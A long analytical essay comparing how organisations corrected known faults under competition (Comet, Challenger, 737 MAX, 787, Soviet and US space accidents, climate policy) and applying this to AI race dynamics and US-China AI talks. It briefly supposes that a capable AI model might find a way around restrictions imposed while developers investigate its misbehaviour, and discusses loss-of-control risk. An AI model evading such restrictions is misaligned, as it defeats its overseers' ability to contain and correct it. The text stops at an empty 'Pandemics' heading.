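On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, immediately grounded its Comets. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the body that certified aircraft considered every cause it could think of, decided that fire was the most likely, and ordered a long list of modifications. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes these as changes to areas suspected of causing a "yet-unknown failure".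 The British government's safety advisers acknowledged that nobody had found the cause but recommended flying again, and services resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

The government's aircraft research establishment then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and simulated repeated flights. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 it had actually made. The court concluded that fatigue had destroyed the aircraft at Elba. The minister told Parliament that the court could not say for certain what happened near Naples because nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

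The establishment's director ordered the test on 18 April, and the cabin burst in late June, less than ten weeks later. If someone had ordered the same test the day after the Elba crash, and engineers had worked as fast, the cabin would have burst a few days before passenger flights resumed.

Nobody ordered it because the 1953 result seemed to have ruled out fatigue in the cabin. But de Havilland had earlier subjected the same test section to twice its normal pressure. The extra pressure permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and relieved the stress there, so the section lasted about six times as long as the complete cabin. The company's chief structural engineer knew this was possible but thought the margin was large enough anyway. AI developers run a similar risk if they train a model on a test and then use the same test to judge whether the model is safe.

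The Comet crashes are weak evidence about competition. De Havilland and BOAC had money and prestige at stake, but the court gave no commercial reason in its account of the decision to resume flights, and nobody at the inquiry suggested that anyone had wilfully taken unnecessary risks. BOAC also grounded its own fleet twice without waiting for an order.

Rivalry mattered more in the aftermath. The Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* notes that finding and fixing the fault took four years, by which time the Douglas DC-8 and the Boeing 707 dominated the market. The Comet's manufacturer bore the losses from making the mistake first, while its American competitors could read the published findings for free and used them too.

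### Challenger

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint soon after launch, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, attributed the loss to failed seals in that joint.

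The first warning came in September 1977, when a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch sent two protest memos in the next fifteen months, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded one of the primary rings by 53 thousandths of an inch. A year later Marshall formally accepted that the backup ring might not work, which meant that one leak could kill the crew. In March 1983 NASA waived its rule against relying on a single part in this way.

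After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch. A ring in a laboratory test had held with 95 thousandths missing, so the two organisations decided to keep flying on a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985 gas removed 171 thousandths from a primary ring, passed it, and started to burn the backup. Marshall responded with a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stop flights until someone had solved the problem or shown why it wouldn't recur. The booster manager waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

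One of the safety checks was causing damage. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joints, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. They raised the pressure twice to make the test more reliable. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with heat damage or leaks in one type of joint went from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the commission they had known the test could make the damage worse.

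The shuttle flew again in September 1988 with a redesigned joint, 32 months after the disaster. The first warning came 100 months before the disaster, which left enough time for three corrections of that length, but nobody completed one.

The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter of its report, "Pressures on the System", to the launch schedule. NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, and the shuttle competed with the European rocket Ariane to launch satellites for paying customers. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990 and flew nine in 1985. The commission concluded that trying to fly so often had strained the whole system.

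Some of the evidence on the O-rings fits this explanation. NASA approved the 1983 waiver less than a week before a launch. Two officials told investigators that its purpose was to let the launch go ahead, although the man who signed it denied this. In December 1985 a Thiokol manager proposed marking the problem as closed while his colleagues were still trying to solve it. He later told the commission's chairman that he did so because he had been asked to.

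According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers warned the evening before the Challenger launch that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Their own executives and Marshall's managers rejected calls for a delay.

After years of going through the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that nobody knowingly traded the crew's safety for the schedule. She calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design didn't allow for, analysed it, and decided it was an acceptable risk. They then compared the next damage they found with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so each step seemed small. Vaughan also found that the waivers, which look like rule-breaking to outsiders, were a normal NASA procedure that required someone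 to justify the flight.

Much of the Rogers Commission's own evidence supports her. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time", and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette. The commission also found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent O-ring damage or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch, so they can't have knowingly accepted that danger.

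But the two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Vaughan accepts that NASA was under pressure to launch, but thinks the pressure had become so ordinary that people no longer noticed how it affected their judgement. If taking the damage seriously means grounding the fleet for years, people will probably accept an analysis showing that the damage is tolerable more readily than one showing that it isn't. Competition can therefore prevent a correction even when everyone involved believes that the system is safe. AI developers could "explain away" failures in the same way, and a rule against deliberate recklessness wouldn't stop it.

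Vaughan's explanation also raises a problem for the argument from competition, because people can get used to danger without any rivals. The shuttle stopped carrying commercial satellites after 1986, but NASA again came to accept repeated damage, this time from pieces of foam that broke off the fuel tank. In 2003 one of these pieces led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and the deaths of its seven crew members. Managers still had a timetable to meet for building the International Space Station, but they had no commercial competitor.

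Competition among the booster manufacturers helped Thiokol's cheap design win the contract, and later gave the company a reason to repair it. When Thiokol won in 1973, NASA's evaluators ranked its proposal last of four for design and development, but its price was the lowest. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his company that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol didn't fix the seals in time.

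### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition is easiest to see in the case of the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with engines that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 aircraft from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing had decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The MAX became the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), has a section called "Competitive Pressure".

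The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. Boeing therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and it left the system out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds if MCAS activated unexpectedly, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

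In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, as reported in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In early December FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, roughly one every three years. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people.

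The estimate of one crash every three years was for an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 132 days is about 11 per cent, but fewer than 400 aircraft were flying at the time, so the chance should have been nearer 1 per cent. Either the FAA was extremely unlucky or it had badly underestimated the danger. Nobody would have accepted fifteen crashes, but officials expected to have the fix within months, and the risk until then looked small. A developer that keeps using a faulty AI model while it prepares the next version could reason in the same way.

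It's much less clear that competition kept the aircraft flying between the two crashes. Boeing had a strong reason to oppose a grounding, which would have stopped deliveries of its best-selling jet while Airbus kept selling. But the decision was the FAA's, and the FAA has no competitors. JURIST's summary of the House report lists production pressures as one of five main factors, along with faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its criticism of Boeing and the FAA may not be definitive, though few people now defend what Boeing did.

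Business Jet Traveler quotes the report as finding "multiple missed opportunities" to make the design safer. Most of these came before the first crash, when Boeing was trying to catch up with the A320neo. Competition therefore seems to have done most of its damage years before there was a warning as clear as a crash.

Regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft within two days of the second crash, and the FAA followed a day later. Boeing needed another 20 months to satisfy the FAA that the aircraft was safe to fly. A repair that long could not have been finished in the 132 days between the crashes, but grounding the fleet would have taken an afternoon. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, so even on purely commercial grounds the company would have done better to ground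 the fleet in 2018.

### The Boeing 787

The same company and regulator had handled an earlier fault much better. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an empty 787 parked at Boston airport. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery started smoking. Nobody had died, but the FAA grounded the American 787s that day, regulators elsewhere followed, and soon none of the 50 in service was flying.

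Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million hours of flight. The fleet had flown for about 52,000 hours and had two failures, when Boeing's rate predicted about 0.005. Investigators never established for certain why the battery cells had short-circuited. Boeing separated the cells better and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. Flights resumed in late April. In January 2014 a battery cell failed on another 787, and the damage stayed inside the box.

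The Comet had also returned to service before investigators knew why it had failed. But its modifications would work only if one of the committee's guesses was right, whereas Boeing assumed that batteries would keep failing and made the failures survivable. Boeing's approach works if people know where the next failure will occur and can contain it. AI developers can try the same approach by restricting what a model can do while they investigate why it misbehaves, though a capable model might find a way around the restriction.

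Having a regulator with the power to ground every 787 clearly helped, because no airline had to worry about losing passengers to another that kept flying its 787s. But the FAA had the same power after the Lion Air crash in 2018 and didn't ground the 737 MAX until a second one crashed. The 787's fault was also impossible to blame on the pilots, because a battery had burned in a parked aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found that the airline's maintenance staff and crew had made mistakes too, so it was possible to believe that a better crew would have coped.

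Caution also carried less commercial risk for Boeing in 2013. It had delivered only 50 of the aircraft, and the closest future competitor, the Airbus A350, had not yet flown, so customers unhappy with the 787 could not switch quickly. Airbus learned from the 787's problems and went back to an older type of battery for the first A350s. The 787 shows that a correction can come in time in an industry with fierce rivals, but the rivalry was weaker then than when Boeing was chasing the A320neo. Grounding one model also doesn't stop the other manufacturer. Similarly, a government that suspended one company's AI model would leave its competitors free to continue, unless their models had the same fault.

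### What accident histories leave out

Challenger launched with its O-ring joints at about freezing point. The evening before, managers had looked at the temperatures of only those earlier flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage. They saw no pattern, because there had been damage in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission included the flights without damage and found that O-rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of about 19°C or more, but on all four flights at about 17°C or less. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

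Histories of disasters have the same gap. Investigators write long reports about warnings people ignored before a crash, but seldom about warnings people ignored without consequences or faults someone quietly fixed. If 90 per cent of aircraft programmes were under commercial pressure, investigators would find such pressure in about 90 per cent of disasters even if it did no harm. Testing whether it does harm requires comparing firms under more and less pressure, including those that had no accidents, as the statistical studies try to do. Adding the 787 doesn't solve the problem, since it is a single case chosen because it ended well.

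Hindsight also makes the fatal warning look clearer than it was. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Rogers Commission that the boosters had seemed among "the least worrisome things" in the programme. Managers had many other open problems, and if they had grounded the shuttle for each one, it would hardly ever have flown. The investigations are therefore better evidence of how corrections fail than of how often competition is the reason.

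Accident histories also come from an industry that survived its mistakes. For both the Comet and the 737 MAX, the clearest warning before the second crash was an earlier crash that killed everyone on board. Aviation became safe over decades as manufacturers learned from such crashes, but AI developers couldn't learn from a failure that killed everyone, including them.

Organisations' responses to failures that harm nobody are therefore the best guide to how AI developers need to behave. Their record is mixed. The FAA grounded the 787 nine days after the first battery fire, but NASA kept launching shuttles for more than four years after first finding a burnt seal.

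## Rivalry between states compared with rivalry between firms

The FAA could ground every American 787 at once, but nobody has that power over two countries racing to build a missile or an AI system. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation because governments routinely get private companies to coordinate. He considers the tools available between countries weaker, such as treaties, international inspectors and export controls. He also doubts that the world should want an authority strong enough to impose a rule on every country, because it would hold so much power.

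States and firms also tolerate different risks. A government has more reason to be careful, because its own citizens would suffer in a catastrophe, while a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. But for the sake of security, governments accept dangers that no company could justify to its shareholders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials could tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind a rival. The people who gave the warning were thinking of the Cold War, when some Americans said they would rather be dead than Red.

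States and firms both keep secrets, but a regulator can make a firm hand over its documents. In March 1961 a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union hid his death until 1986. Three American astronauts died in a fire in pure oxygen in 1967. Americans had already had oxygen fires in their own test chambers, so the claim that Soviet openness would have saved the astronauts is doubtful.

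The United States and China should find it easier to strike a bargain than a dozen companies would. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but the leading developers are in those two. Companies may also need a government's permission to bargain at all. According to Spider's Web's *Giganci AI przestraszyli się i chcą zwolnić*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Washington involved partly so that regulators don't treat a safety agreement between competitors as illegal collusion.

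Verification is harder between states. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what the systems can do are imprecise. Carlsmith sees some leverage in frontier AI's need for huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Inspectors could monitor the chips even if they couldn't judge the models. That would work less well over time if, as Rendall and colleagues expect, better algorithms let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

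### Three accidents in the space race

The American and Soviet rocket programmes of the 1960s show how rivalry between states affected the correction of known faults. The table gives the date of each accident and, in the last row, the time until the programme's next attempt.

| | R-16 | Apollo 1 | Soyuz 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 24 October 1960 | 27 January 1967 | 24 April 1967 |
| Deadline | Anniversary of the Russian Revolution, 7 November | A Moon landing by the end of 1969 | May Day 1967 |
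| Known beforehand | A leak and electrical faults in a fuelled rocket | A cabin full of oxygen and flammable material | Serious failures in all three uncrewed tests |
| Next flight | 101 days later | 623 days later (crewed) | 551 days later (crewed) |

The R-16 was a Soviet intercontinental missile. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme for NASA, describes how the missile's first launch went wrong. Technicians found a leak and electrical faults after they had filled the tanks with corrosive propellants that ignite on contact with each other. Draining the rocket would have taken time, so the men in charge had the repairs done with the tanks full and people crowded around the pad. About half an hour before the planned launch, the second-stage engine fired and burned through the stage below it.

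The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who was sitting near the rocket. Published counts of the victims run from under 80 to more than 120. The official inquiry blamed hasty decisions and recommended no punishments. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press didn't describe the explosion until 1989. Another missile of the same type flew 101 days later. People may still have learned from the accident in that time, since much of the fault lay in procedures that were quick to change.

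All three uncrewed tests before Soyuz 1 had gone badly. One spacecraft went out of control and destroyed itself, one burned with its rocket on the launch pad, and the third returned with a hole in its heat shield. But the Soviet Union had gone two years without a crewed flight, and its leaders wanted one by May Day. Vladimir Komarov took off on 23 April 1967. A solar panel failed to open, and he died the next day when his main parachute failed to come out of its container. People often say that politicians sent him up knowing the spacecraft would kill him.

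The claim that engineers had listed 203 faults and that Yuri Gagarin tried to get the list to the Soviet leader comes from one former KGB officer, and historians distrust it. The official inquiry concluded that air pressure had squeezed the parachute's container, while some engineers later suspected that a sticky residue from the factory had held the parachute in. The tests had not revealed the parachute fault, so the deadline didn't override a warning about it, but it did cut short the testing that might have revealed it.

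A fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the ground. It spread through a cabin of pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, and the hatch, which opened inwards, took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA's review board found many deficiencies in design and workmanship but never established what had started the fire. According to *Chariots for Apollo* (1979), NASA's official history of the spacecraft, an executive at the contractor General Electric had warned the programme's manager in writing four months before the fire that the safe record of pure oxygen on previous spacecraft shouldn't reassure him too much.

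NASA then stopped crewed flights for more than 20 months. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air for launch. Apollo 7 flew in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon nine months later, so the United States won a race for prestige despite the long pause to make corrections.

The pause set the United States back less than it seems to have. NASA kept flying without crews, and it needed those flights because the Saturn V Moon rocket didn't fly until November 1967 and the lunar lander was late too. The United States was already well ahead. It had sent ten crews into orbit since the last Soviet one, and the Soviet government had approved a Moon landing only in 1964, three years after President Kennedy set the American goal. The Soviet Union also stopped flying crews for 18 months after Komarov's death.

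NASA couldn't be sure of any of this in early 1967. So Apollo is good evidence that a leader can pause and stay ahead when the repair takes less time than its lead, but weak evidence that governments will pause when they think the race is close. The pressure returned as soon as the capsule was ready. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V to carry a crew, when American intelligence expected a Soviet crew to try the same trip. Historians disagree about whether the expected Soviet flight or the delay to the lunar lander did more to bring Apollo 8 forward.

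### How far ahead the United States is in AI

Estimates of the American AI lead over China depend on what people measure. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. It later estimated a four-month lag for open models, which suggests a smaller gap because Chinese companies make many of the best open models. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much larger gap in hardware, saying China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

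The gap in chips and the gap between models are compatible, because a country with worse chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users but can still copy a good idea within months. For a pause, the gap between models matters more at first, because it shows how soon a rival would catch up. NASA's pause was three to five times as long as a lead of four to seven months. The chip gap would start to matter in a longer US pause, because China might then find it hard to advance much further.

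The US government has not always acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues note that it loosened its export controls and let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### Trump's answer to calls for a slowdown

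In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to pace themselves, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he also called the idea of AI taking over the world "a hoax".

By November Trump sounded more flexible. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, but wouldn't accept "a deep second position" behind China. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, mentioned that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent. According to Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, and that the risk was less real than people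 said and could be managed.

Eleven days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Trump also told CBS, wrongly, that China had no guardrails. China has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023, although they deal mostly with content and do little about loss of control. The mistake matters because he uses China as a reason to limit rules at home. Lautier notes that in his executive order of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When a government gives up regulation because it fears a foreign rival, it also leaves its own companies to race each other.

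### The dialogue with China

At their September summit, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

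On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as translated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported at the time that officials still had to settle how the incident channel would work.

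The next day Bessent announced what he considered one of the trip's main achievements, an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. They also haven't defined what counts as major or said how much a human would have to do.

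Ordinary military diplomacy is a little further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officers from both countries held two rounds of talks in November on crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea. They are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress is slow because people within the US administration disagree about it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

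If the incident channel works, it will help people notice failures, which is the first stage of a correction loop. Sharing test methods may help them diagnose those failures. But neither measure obliges a country to repair a fault, or to wait while the other country repairs one, and rivalry does the most harm at those stages.

### Whether rivalry rules out restraint

Some people think that no agreement could hold. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger won't slow a race if everyone would suffer from it equally. Suppose a rival will deploy its AI whatever happens, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent whoever goes first. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 points, and a country that waits gets nothing. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 points more than waiting.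 The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out however large it is.

Tan concludes that smaller disasters won't stop the race either, because the prize is still there afterwards. If that is right, survivable failures would give states no reason to correct anything, and a slow takeoff would lose most of its advantage. The space race seems to be only a weak counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped crewed flights after fatal accidents in 1967, although neither had reached the Moon, but each accident hurt only the country that had it, and a state has its own reasons to protect its astronauts. A failure that harmed both countries equally would be a better test of Tan's claim.

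The calculation also depends on the rival deploying no matter what the other country does. If each country would wait provided the other did too, as in a stag hunt, restraint would lower the risk for both, and the benefit would be greater the worse a catastrophe would be. Tan acknowledges that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research institute, cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

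It therefore matters whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also say that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than outsiders and gain from competitive policies, although some of the people involved probably believe what they say.

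In 1960, during the Cold War arms race, American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American intelligence had found that the United States was ahead.

Xi's calls for cooperation are weaker evidence than they seem that China isn't racing, because a country that is behind benefits when the leading country slows down. China could also have a secret programme that its public behaviour doesn't reveal. Rendall and colleagues accept that even a false claim that China is racing could lead it to start if it hears the claim often enough. That is a reason for American leaders to stop repeating the claim, but it also means that proving it false in 2024 wouldn't show what China is doing in 2027.

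In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that coming second in AI would be a disaster for a country only in a fast takeoff, when a lead of a few months could become overwhelming overnight. Nobody won the race for electricity or cars in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a slightly worse version. He concludes that people who insist on winning should be the most worried about alignment, because he expects nobody to have time to fix the AI's faults in a fast takeoff.

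This is awkward for Trump, who dismisses the danger of AI taking over but thinks that the winner takes everything. The two views can be reconciled, since someone could expect AI to decide wars while remaining under control. A small lead might also matter more in a slow takeoff than Alexander allows, because a few months with a better hacking tool could be enough to do serious damage. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to act in a crisis. Still, if Alexander is roughly right, falling a little behind is least dangerous for a country in a slow takeoff.

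Others want to race first and use the lead for safety later. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to "cash in" part of it on alignment. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead, and warns that a developer has only as much time as its lead gives it, which may not be much if everyone is racing to build one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety at all. They would rather start with joint safety research, which could help whichever country wins the race and might succeed even if broader agreements fail.

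### Which rivalry leaves less time

At the end of 2026, rivalry between American companies probably prevents more corrections than rivalry with China does. A model typically leads for about seven weeks, so an American company that stops for a repair will usually fall behind another American company before a Chinese one catches up. A rule that bound all American developers would remove the fear of falling behind one another. It could give them four to seven months for repairs before the United States lost its lead, and perhaps longer if Chinese companies depend partly on copying American models.

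How much a domestic rule would achieve depends on how long a repair takes. With a seven-month lead, American developers could complete two three-month correction loops or one six-month loop, but not a 12-month one. They could also use the lead only once, unless they later rebuilt it. Export controls might lengthen the lead but would make China less willing to bargain. A domestic rule would therefore be enough for short repairs, but for long ones the United States would need to either get China's agreement or accept falling behind for a while.

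Rivalry between states becomes a more serious obstacle than rivalry between firms if repairs take longer than a state's lead over its rivals, or if a government refuses to regulate its companies because of a foreign rival. Trump's statements suggest that such a refusal is already partly happening. The obstacle would also grow if the most capable systems moved into secret military programmes. A company's customers, courts and regulators may find out about a failure, but a state can keep a military failure secret, as the Soviet Union did for 29 years with the R-16 missile explosion.

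## Long warnings: climate change and pandemics

People who welcome a slow takeoff assume that societies will use the extra time. Scientists described the dangers of climate change and pandemics years before most of the harm occurred, so both cases show what governments and companies do with a long warning.

### Climate change

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5. In the report's foreword, Verner Suomi wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021.

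In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC predicted warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing. The true rate has been closer to 0.2°C. The IPCC also thought measurements probably wouldn't confirm the effect of emissions beyond doubt for another ten years or more, so governments had to act on a forecast. They agreed a climate treaty in 1992 and limits on rich countries' emissions in 1997, at Kyoto. In Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C.

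| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | About 20 |
| 1990 | First IPCC report | About 23 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | About 35 |
| 2025 | Ten years after Paris | 38.4 |
| 2026 | Projection | 38.2 |

More than half of the carbon dioxide people have ever released from fossil fuels has entered the air since 1990. The last two figures come from Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026), which gives a range for 2026 from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. A fall would be the first since 2020, but it would be partly due to the war in Iran, which made oil expensive. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects emissions to rebound when the oil tensions end.

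In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that countries had lost the chance to keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. On the best remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said "We procrastinated," as quoted in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

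Delay has made climate change harder to limit. The earlier target required countries to cut emissions by 5 per cent a year from 2019. The new one permits more warming but requires cuts of 5.7 per cent a year from 2025, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Those cuts would reduce emissions by 45 per cent by 2035, while countries' pledges would reduce them by 11 to 15 per cent. Countries would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, or eight years of global emissions, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) notes, though nobody knows whether that is possible.

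Still, people did use some of the warning time. Around 2015, researchers expected existing policies to lead to roughly 3.5°C of warming by 2100. UNEP now expects 2.8°C, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) expects 2.7°C. Some of the improvement comes from changes in method, to which the abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's drop. Climate Action Tracker finds that helpful and harmful policies have cancelled each other out for five years, so progress has stopped for now.

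The largest achievement is cheap clean energy. Since 2010 the cost of electricity from new large solar plants has fallen by about 90 per cent, and the price of battery packs has fallen even more. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that solar power had grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026). Germany and other countries subsidised solar panels when they were expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then competed fiercely on price. Competition therefore made cutting emissions cheaper, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about AI. This was possible because customers want cheap electricity whether or not they care about the climate.

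Researchers disagree about how much rivalry contributed to the delay. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so it may prefer to free-ride by leaving the cuts to others. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Canada left the Kyoto agreement in 2011, complaining that it didn't cover the United States or China.

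But the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reviewed the evidence in 2020 and found little sign that free-riding explains climate policy. Governments tended to act, or not, regardless of what other countries did, and the main fights were between industries at home. According to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026), 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade. This also counts against free-riding, although 124 countries increased theirs and some of the 63 may have had other reasons.

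Lobbying, disbelief and changes of government all did harm. Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that President Trump has called climate change a hoax. He has also complained that the agreement favours China and India. Rivalry seems to have mattered more as an argument for people who already opposed emissions cuts than as a separate cause.

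### Pandemics

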